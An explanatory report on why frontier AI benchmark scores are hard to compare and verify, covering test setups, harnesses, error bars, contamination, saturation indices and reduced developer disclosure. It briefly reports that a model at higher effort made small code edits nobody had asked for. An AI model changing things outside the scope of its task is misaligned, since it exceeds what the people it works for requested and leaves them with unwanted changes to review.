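# Why benchmark saturation and declining lab disclosure make frontier AI models hard to compare and verify

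## How a model gets a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The models discussed here are large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text, computer code or commands. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a model. Buyers, researchers and governments use these tables to judge which model is strongest. Most of the scores are self-reported, meaning that the developer both measured and published them.

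Benchmark scores have become harder to rely on. The leading models score close together near the top of many tests, developers publish less than they used to about how they build and test models, and outsiders who repeat a test sometimes get a different result. All three problems arise from the choices behind a score: the task, the prompt, the software around the model, the model version, the thinking time allowed, the number of attempts, and how answers are graded and results averaged.

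### A simple case: GPQA Diamond

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65% of them right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite spending more than half an hour on average with free use of the web. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Random guessing scores 25% on average. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the benchmark came out, scored 39%. By September 2026 the best models scored about 95%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new releases because it was saturated (*GPQA Diamond*), meaning that the top models scored too near the maximum for the test to distinguish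 them reliably.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives a sample question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The model must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly distinguish them. A short-lived state has a slightly blurred energy, here by a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, so only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is correct.

The evaluator wraps this question in a prompt, the text that goes to the model. In its prompt, Vals AI asks the model to reason step by step and then end with "The correct answer is" followed by a letter. The grader, a line of code, searches the reply for that phrase and checks the letter against the key. A reply with the right physics in the wrong format scores zero. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, is similarly strict. Under its rule, an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%,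 well below what guessing would score, because it formatted its answers poorly.

Other evaluators set up the test differently. The benchmark's creators released code for it, but practitioners now mostly rewrite the test to fit their own software. Epoch AI compared four public versions: one from the research group EleutherAI, two from OpenAI and one from the chip company Groq. The versions differ in the prompt, the system message (a standing instruction that precedes the question) and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

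| Public version | What the prompt asks for | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step thinking | None | 0.0 for models reached over the internet |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | A letter as the final answer | None | 1.0 |
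| Groq, openbench | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much, so the six-point difference may be entirely due to chance. The prompt's wording probably matters little for a recent model on a test this plain, and Epoch AI's own GPQA Diamond scores for eight developers' models were close to the published ones.

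### Which model, and how much thinking

Scores listed under the same model name can come from different setups, partly because safeguards can make a model refuse benchmark questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted organisations and has fewer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports two scores from Vals AI's tests of that model on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The score was 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, served as a fallback and answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. A customer might encounter either behaviour, depending on whether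 the fallback is switched on, and neither score measures Fable 5's knowledge alone.

A score also depends on test-time compute, the computing a model does while it answers, for example on longer reasoning. Developers usually expose it as an "effort" setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses maximum effort as its standard setup and averages scores over five trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, instead reports "the maximum at any effort". The two conventions are similar, but choosing the best score from several settings benefits slightly from chance.

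Higher effort settings also cost more to run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model takes about 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task on the firm's composite index. The score on the chart was measured at that setting and does not apply to a cheaper one.

The number of attempts can change what a score means. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, with one attempt at each task and 99.2% with four. The second score counts a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds. Averaging over attempts, by contrast, makes the estimate steadier without counting a task as solved because of one lucky try. Epoch AI typically runs a model through GPQA Diamond 16 times and reports the average.

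### A harder case: an agentic coding task

In an agentic test, the model has to carry out a job over many steps. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, has 150 such tasks drawn from real changes to open-source software. One involves fixing bugs in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. According to Anthropic's system card, the model gets a copy of the project's code and a description of one issue. It then works without human help inside a container, a closed-off computing environment, until it submits a patch, a set of changes to the code.

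A language model cannot open a file or run a program unaided. It relies on a harness (some sources say "scaffold"), which is the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools and limits. The harness passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and determines what happens when the record of the session grows too long. GPQA Diamond needs hardly any harness, but a coding test measures the harness as well as the model. The results that Epoch AI collects for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, are therefore for pairs of agent and model. Changing the harness can change a score greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own.

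The computer used to run a benchmark can also affect an agent's score. An agent fails a task if it runs out of memory partway through, whereas a multiple-choice answer is the same on a fast or slow machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that computing resources alone could move scores on an older version of Terminal-Bench by 6 points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used that study's method to reset the time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0.

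Grading a code patch takes more judgement than checking a multiple-choice answer. FrontierCode first runs unit tests, small programs hidden from the model that check whether the code behaves as it should. It then applies a weighted list of quality criteria, some of which another AI model grades. Any change to a file outside the task's scope counts as a failure, even if it is correct and useful. Because of this rule, Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher effort it solved more of the problems but also added small edits nobody had asked for. A reader who treated the score as a measure of coding ability alone would wrongly conclude that the model codes worse at higher effort.

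Agents' results also vary from run to run, because an early choice can change the steps that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 runs on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two harnesses. Scores from a single pass through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. Some variation remained at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

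### How much of a score is chance

Averaging is the last step, and the average has a margin of error that launch tables mostly leave out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its creators could have written. Another draw would have given the same model a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For questions marked right or wrong, with one answer to each, it is

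SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. A model that scores 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 0.025, which is 2.5 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 80% to 90%. Because n sits under a square root, halving the error would take four times as many questions.

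Repeated attempts average out the model's own inconsistency, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using one particular set of 198 questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can remove more than two thirds of it.

The gap between two models' scores includes the sampling error in both. If both score around 85%, the standard error of the gap is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.6 points, so the gap has to reach about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends calculating the difference question by question. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the shared variation cancels. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the standard error of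 the gap falls to about 2.5 points. This method requires each model's result on every question, which a table of averages does not include.

### Comparing models and verifying scores

To compare models in a benchmark table, readers need to know whether each model took the same test under the same conditions. Verifying a score is a separate task, which requires knowing whether someone else can obtain the same result.

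Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores can be verified and still not allow a direct comparison between models. Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% and Claude Fable 5 at 42.0%. The public leaderboard lists them at 51.8% and 44.5% with the same harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, and these differences are within the noise. Alongside these figures, Anthropic cites the leaderboard's 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's harness, Codex CLI. The gap is therefore between two products, each a model plus its maker's software, and the scores alone don't show how much of it comes from the models.

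OpenAI's launch table lists scores of 63.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 57.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on "Internal Database Migration Tasks". The comparison is good if OpenAI treated both models alike, but nobody can check it without the tasks.

A fair comparison requires knowing, for every model, the version of the task set, the prompt, the harness and its limits, the exact model tested, what happened to refused questions, the effort setting, the number of attempts and the grading rule. It also requires standard errors or, better, results for each question. Small differences in test conditions can matter when scores are close. On the extended version of FrontierCode, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 64.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 63.6%, and discloses in a footnote that Astra ran with an extra instruction to avoid "unrelated cleanup". OpenAI adds that it did not tune the wording to the test. Anthropic had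 found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but reported its scores without one. Given that difference in conditions, a lead of 0.9 points is too small to show that Astra is better at these tasks.

Verifying one model's score requires most of the same facts, plus the tasks and their answers, the harness and grading code, access to the model as the developer tested it, and enough money for the run. The system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards, is the natural place for these facts. The check itself is an independent rerun, in which someone other than the developer repeats the test. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI publishes its code and a log of every answer, so readers can see how the model gained or lost each point. Epoch AI also notes that others often leave out the prompt and temperature, which makes it hard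 to find out why two scores differ.

Successfully rerunning a benchmark does not rule out contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in a model's training data, because a model that has seen the answers will score just as well for an outsider as for its developer. The main defence is a held-out set of test tasks, which the benchmark's owner keeps from developers so that they cannot train models on them. However, keeping the tasks secret makes scores harder to verify. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize, which keeps a private set of puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it retain their prompts for 30 days, and the prompts would have contained the puzzles.

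## Three views of how far published scores can be trusted

Researchers disagree about how much these difficulties matter and what is to blame. Stanford University's annual AI Index says that comparing models and checking developers' claims are both becoming unreliable. Others, who rely largely on measurements by Epoch AI, regard the scores as noisy but broadly sound. After auditing two coding benchmarks, OpenAI blamed the use of existing public material to build tests, and it wants specialists to write new ones in private.

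### Comparison and checking are both failing

The AI Index is a yearly collection of data from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the opening message of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), its co-chairs, the computer scientists Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, say that benchmarks are saturating, the leading developers disclose less, and independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. At a launch event in April, the lead author, Sha Sajadieh, complained that information about the models is shrinking while the models grow more powerful, and called the situation "a true structural problem," according to the transcript, Brookings' *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026).

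The evidence that leading models have converged comes mostly from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings modelled on those used in chess. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the Index's chapter on capabilities, reports that fewer than 25 points separated the top four developers in March 2026, down from about 97 a year earlier. By the chess formula, a 97-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, while Anthropic's 22-point lead over fourth-placed OpenAI means winning about 53%. Arena ratings have no maximum, so theuneven votes have narrowed either because the models are about equally good or because voters can't see the difference, and not because of saturation.

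Each of the three problems makes the others worse, as contamination shows. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a two-point lead amounts to ten tasks. Ten extra solutions in a model's training data can therefore decide which model comes first when the leaders are two points apart, though they made no real difference when the gap was twenty points. Only the developer knows what the training data contained, and Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish even its size for several of their largest models. Critics said in 2025 that Meta had used specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to climb leaderboards and might have trained on test data, which Meta disputed. Outsiders can probe a model for memorised answers, but finding none does not prove that the training data was clean.

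Saturation also means that a fair comparison needs more detail. As models approach the maximum score on multiple-choice tests, evaluators turn to agentic ones, where the harness affects scores far more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

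Missing detail weakens independent checks. Epoch AI once measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a Claude model, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings that it could not identify. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the developer overstated its model's performance or the outside evaluator set up the test badly.

People who use tests to judge how dangerous a model might be also worry that a saturated test no longer puts an upper limit on what the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved over 80% of METR's tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the resulting estimate was 12 hours, with an upper confidence bound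 of 60 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or "just a statistical artifact".

Some of the Index's claims are better supported than others. The capabilities chapter refers to documented cases in which independent testing produced lower scores, but does not say how often this happens. Its figure for faulty questions, up to 42% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, looks like a misreading. The chart behind it plots "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detector ranks as most suspect, not the share of faulty questions in the whole test.

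### Scores are noisy but broadly sound

No single organisation holds the more confident view in full. Its starting point appears in a footnote to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of how tests lose their discriminating power, the ability to show a real difference between two models. According to the footnote, saturation of a valid benchmark means that one can consider the task "solved". On this reading, several models' scores of around 95% on GPQA Diamond are useful because they show that all of these models can answer such questions. A buyer who still has to choose between them needs a harder test or can compare their prices.

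Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, goes further in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* "A saturated benchmark is not a problem," he says, even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it still replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He calls the present a "golden age of benchmarking." His rule of thumb is that if someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails, that task can be made into a benchmark.

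Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes where such tests might come from. Classic benchmarks used text-only questions that were quick to do, easy to grade and better suited to human experts than to models. That combination no longer works, but relaxing any one of its conditions opens up areas that are "far from saturated", though testing them takes more time and money. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, drops the short time limit. A model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code, and the test's makers can raise the difficulty by choosing a larger program. Models improved quickly on this test too, and had saturated many of its early tasks by the time of the podcast, before MirrorCode's release.

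The claim that scores replicate rests mainly on Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond reruns, in which every published score was less than three points off. Epoch AI concludes that systematic over-estimation is rare, though it tested only one benchmark and one model per developer.

Rankings may be more reliable than scores. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a new version released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models scored higher but ranked in a similar order. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer key takes a point from every model that solves the problem, so it lowers all the scores and changes the gaps between them less.

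An earlier FrontierMath result offers some evidence against contamination. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in its hardest tier, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five from the withheld set. That is a quarter of the withheld problems and about a tenth of those OpenAI could access. Contamination should produce the opposite pattern, although eight problems is a small sample.

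Epoch AI's staff are divided. In the podcast, Tom Adamczewski, the engineer behind MirrorCode, says that in 2020 he would have expected a model that could answer half of GPQA's questions to change the economy far more than such models did. He suspects that something about long, real-world work is hard to capture in a test. Burnham replies that a benchmark only ever supported claims about tasks like the ones it contains. *Why benchmarking is hard*, also from Epoch AI, is closer to the AI Index in warning that any two scores are hard to compare.

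### Public tests are the main fault

OpenAI mostly blames how people build benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from public software projects, together with the tests that came with the original fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) traces two faults to this material. Developers train models on public code, so a model may have already seen the fix. The tests also often require details that the bug report never mentions, so they reject working solutions.

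The two faults interact because a model that has memorised the original fix can also supply the details that the tests require but the task doesn't state. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on a problem were more likely to pass it. This counts against the argument that flawed tasks hurt all models alike, since a flawed task can favour a model that was trained on the answer.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were also broken. It gave a similar diagnosis, that programmers write bug reports and tests to work with one another, often over a long exchange, and the results seldom form a clean, self-contained exam. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write coding benchmarks specifically to test models.

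OpenAI's example of the alternative is GDPval, its own test of professional work. Specialists write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each piece of finished work as a whole. OpenAI concedes that this takes a lot of resources but considers it increasingly necessary. Scientific American describes a similar effort in mathematics, a contest called First Proof, whose organisers solicited problems from mathematicians and paid experts to grade the models' proofs during two days at Harvard. Burnham also favours human grading, and cites the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the judges marked Google's anonymous entry by the same process they used for the students. Tests like these are too slow to run on every new model the day it appears.

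Privately written tests have their own weaknesses. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the original problems described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and a large share of them still needed correcting. Private tasks can also saturate, and GDPval is already close to saturated, by Burnham's account. OpenAI could audit the two coding benchmarks because their tasks were public. A test is harder to trust if its developer writes the tasks, keeps them secret and hires the graders, because nobody outside can audit it.

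### The disputed questions

The Arena votes suggest that the leading models are alike, at least to the people voting, but models with similar averages can have different strengths. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that Anthropic's Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their position on that scale would predict. The top models can also cluster well below a test's ceiling, the highest score that ability alone could earn. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies evaluation methods, calls this stagnation and distinguishes it from saturation. Stagnation can end when someone builds a new kind of model.

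After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the test. If the unsolved tasks are sound, the models still had about a fifth of the test to master. If most of those tasks are broken, 80.9% was already near the highest achievable score, and the small gain is not evidence that progress in coding had slowed.

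**Do reported scores replicate?** The good replication results come from GPQA Diamond and may not carry over to agentic tests. The answer also depends on how much precision a reader needs. Agreement to within three points is reassuring for judging roughly what a model can do, but it is little help in choosing between two models that are one point apart.

Much of the information that the AI Index counts as missing has no direct bearing on comparing models. Developers released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 without their training code, but nobody needs that code to give two models the same questions. The contents of the training data do matter, because of contamination. So do the test settings, which a developer could publish without revealing how it built the model. Gil drew a related distinction in an interview with Ballon (2026), in *AI in 2026*, saying that companies routinely report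 how well their models perform but are much less consistent about reporting safety and reliability.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors produce all the benchmark scores in a model release and publish them at launch. If a company wanted to use its own harness, the auditor would report one score with that harness and one with a standard setup. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding, but companies would have no seats on the auditors' boards. Scores would be easier to compare, and developers would no longer produce them. The auditors could rule out contamination only if they could also inspect the training data, and everyone else would then have to trust their findings.

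## When high scores stop telling strong models apart

The best models answer about 95% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly, which leaves about ten for a better model to get right. A model at 95% leads one at 94% by two questions, and another run could easily reverse their order. People who call such a test saturated may mean that models have matched human experts, that scores have hit the maximum, or only that scores have stopped rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines saturation in a way that anyone can apply to a public leaderboard, and counts how many well-known benchmarks meet the definition.

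### An index of saturation

Under this definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. The definition doesn't consider human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably. Stagnation can end. According to the conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 stagnated until developers found new ways to build models.

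To put a number on this, the researchers take the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, both as fractions. They first estimate how much the gap between the two could vary by chance on a test of n tasks:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n )

This combines the standard errors of the two scores. The next step measures the actual gap in units of that error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

By the usual 95% standard, chance could explain the gap if R is 1.96 or less. The last step turns R into an index between 0 and 1:

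S = exp(−R²)

If the fifth model scores the same as the first, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap grows, S drops quickly towards 0. The researchers call saturation "very high" from 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below that.

Suppose the best model solves 88% of 500 tasks and the fifth best solves 81%, a gap of 35 tasks. With n = 500, the standard error is 2.3 points, R is about 3.1 and S is below 0.001, so the benchmark clearly separates the two models. But the study replaces n with its square root, which treats the 500 tasks as if there were only about 22. For the same scores, this change alone raises the standard error to 10.8 points, lowers R to about 0.65 and raises S to about 0.66, just short of high saturation.

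The researchers shrink n because benchmarks range from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have tiny standard errors and rarely count as saturated. This keeps the index usable across tests of very different sizes, but the reduced n does not show how noisy the scores are. Shrinking n has a large effect even on the study's five example benchmarks. In the table below, the reduced-size columns come from the study, and the full-size columns apply the same formulas with the actual number of tasks.

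| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth, in points | R, reduced size | S, reduced size | R, full size | S, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 1.40 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 2.88 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 4.15 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | 8.70 | below 0.01 |

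LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, goes from highly saturated to not saturated. MATH-500 drops to "low" saturation, although its R of 1.40 means that chance could still explain the gap, so the index's labels can disagree with the usual significance test. The study says that Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, distinguishes models well, but at the reduced size its R of 1.23 would fail the study's own test for telling models apart.

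Using the full size would not resolve this, because luck accounts for part of the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. If five equally able models took a test once each, R would average about 1.6 at the full size and exceed 1.96 about 29% of the time. An R of 1.6 gives an S of about 0.07, so the index would indicate low saturation even though the models don't differ at all. At the reduced size, the same five models on a 500-task test would typically get an S of nearly 0.9, which correctly indicates high saturation.

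The error may also be larger than the textbook formula gives. Leaderboards often mix results from different harnesses and settings, and adding tasks doesn't remove that variation. A standard error of 10.8 points is hard to defend when one evaluator ran all the models in the same way, but it is more plausible for a table assembled from several developers' announcements.

### Comparing models question by question

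The formula for SE treats the two models as if they had taken separate tests. Miller's question-by-question comparison accounts for both models answering the same questions, so it can detect much smaller gaps.

Questions that both models solve, or that both fail, say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If model A alone solves a questions and model B alone solves b, the gap between their scores is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is

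SE = √( a + b − (a − b)²/n ) / n

Two models that score 88% and 85% on 500 tasks differ by 15 tasks. If their failures were unrelated, we would expect about 66 tasks that only the better model solved and 51 that only the weaker one solved. The standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. But if the models mostly failed on the same tasks, there might be 30 tasks that only the better one solved and 15 that only the weaker one solved. The averages would be the same, but the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the gap would be 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass the usual significance threshold.

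The saturation study had only the averages on public leaderboards, so it treated scores as independent. Some of the benchmarks it counts as saturated might still separate the top models if evaluators released results for each question. Pairing removes the variation that comes from sharing a set of questions, but it does not correct for a difference in harness or effort setting, which can favour one model on every question.

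### What the 60 benchmarks showed

The researchers collected 190 benchmarks from 61 documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests with a clear scoring procedure and a usable leaderboard, and they required most of them to appear in at least five developers' reports. They then added some widely cited tests and others that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each test's age, size, format, languages, known faults and other properties.

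Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high category. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also reports how much these categories depend on the study's settings. When the researchers compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth, 48% of benchmarks kept their category. Only 18% (11 of the 60) did when they used the full number of tasks, and 23% did when they ignored the number of tasks. Most of the benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one. Their order from most to least saturated was much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others than about how many are saturated, because the "nearly half" figure depends on the chosen settings.

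The figure of 29 also mixes saturation with stagnation. The definition requires scores near the ceiling, but the researchers seldom know where the ceiling is, so they use the best observed score instead, and every benchmark automatically meets that requirement. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an S of 0.99 even though its top scores are around 79%, which the researchers interpret as stagnation.

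Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had top scores near 100%. All but one of the writing tests were also highly saturated, yet most had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar argues that some tasks have a ceiling below 100% because the prompt doesn't contain everything that determines a good answer. More context can supply missing facts, but it can't settle readers' disagreements about taste. If Majumdar is right, a writing test on which the leading models all score 70% may already be at its ceiling. The low scores could also mean that the models share a weakness or that the graders are inconsistent, and the index can't distinguish between these explanations.

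The researchers' sample entry for GPQA Diamond lists a top score of 87.7%, but the top score had risen to about 95% by September 2026. The entry also wrongly lists 564 questions instead of 198. Correcting the question count would raise the benchmark's index from about 0.80 to 0.88, which is still in the "high" category.

The study's most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of tasks. Among benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age became a more consistent predictor in a regression that also controlled for size, format, popularity and other properties. The researchers suggest that developers gradually tune their models to a test that stays the same, though they say their data can't establish the cause. A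 simpler possible explanation is that the older tests were written to challenge weaker models.

The finding on test size follows partly from the index's formula, which includes the number of tasks, n. In the example with scores of 88% and 81%, going from 500 tasks to 2,000 lowers S from 0.66 to 0.43 with no change in the scores. Writing larger tests is still good advice, because more tasks make a small difference easier to detect, but the correlation would appear even if large tests had no other advantage.

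Under the heading "Myth Busting", the slides list private test sets first among safeguards that don't prevent saturation. The evidence for this is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Thirty-one of the 60 fell below the threshold for high saturation, so four drawn at random would all fall below it about 7% of the time. Even if all four private benchmarks had fallen below it, a simple count could not have ruled out chance at the usual 5% level. The study found no measurable protection, but it could have missed a large effect.

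Keeping a test set secret guards against contamination, but it doesn't stop models from getting better at the task. If the leading models all score 97% on a held-out set, the most likely explanation is that they can do the task.

In the same study, open-ended tests were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and the two groups were similar in size (31 and 28) and age. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests held up better than crowdsourced tests of comparable age. The researchers name ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, among the tests that remained unsaturated for a long time. They recommend that benchmark owners publish confidence intervals, refresh the tasks and decide in advance when to retire a test. In their slides, they also warn that regulators often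 can't update a fixed list of benchmarks as quickly as the tests become outdated. If such a test is also flawed, high scores may convince officials that models have mastered a capability that nobody has measured properly.

### Are the leading models really alike?

A saturated benchmark leaves open whether the models are equally good or the test is too easy to show which is better. Arena avoids the second problem, because its ratings have no ceiling. The chess formula behind them converts a lead of d points into an expected share of votes:

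share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026, 22 rating points separated the first and fourth developers on the leaderboard, so the leader's model would be expected to win about 53% of direct votes between the two. Ignoring ties, around 1,000 such votes would be enough to show that the lead wasn't luck. A leaderboard can therefore establish the order of two models that most users would find nearly interchangeable.

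The average may hide a larger difference on hard prompts. Suppose four fifths of the prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, so votes on them split evenly. If the stronger model wins 66% of the votes on the remaining fifth, its overall share is still only 53%. The 66% share would be a substantial lead for a customer with mostly hard questions, and Arena's overall rating can't rule out such a gap. There have also been separate complaints that some developers tested private variants on Arena before choosing which model to release.

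Models with similar scores on one test can have very different scores on another. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models from ten developers on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, using mostly self-reported scores from before April 2026. The five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of six or seven of its 500 tasks. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the same five models' scores spanned 9.1 points. That gap is more than two standard errors, although a large gap is more likely when comparing the best and worst of five models.

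Coding and science scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.72, but predictions of a model's score on the GPQA Diamond science test from its coding score had a 95% margin of about 16 points either way. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13 points lower on the science test than its coding score would suggest, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher. Relative strengths in coding and science can therefore differ even between models from the same developer, and a coding leaderboard gives limited information to a buyer who wants help with chemistry.

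### Combining many tests into one scale

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around the limits of any single test. It fits a statistical model to the scores of 264 AI models on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 rely on developers' own figures, but nearly all of these are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, that have little effect on how today's leading models rank. A model needs at least four scores to be included, but it does not need a score on every benchmark. If two models each share some benchmarks with a third, the overlap helps place all three on one scale.

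Epoch AI adjusts scores from different tests to make them comparable. On a four-option multiple-choice test, it shifts the 25% expected from guessing to zero. If a benchmark has known errors, it also rescales the scores so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different effort settings, the index uses the highest. This suits the goal of measuring the most a model can do, but it gives a small advantage to models that evaluators have tested in more ways, and it doesn't account for what the best setting costs.

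Methods that put ability on a common scale usually assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve. A model far too weak for a test scores near zero. As its ability rises past the test's difficulty, its score climbs steeply, and then the curve flattens as the score approaches the ceiling. In the standard version, with ability A and difficulty D, the expected score is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − D)))

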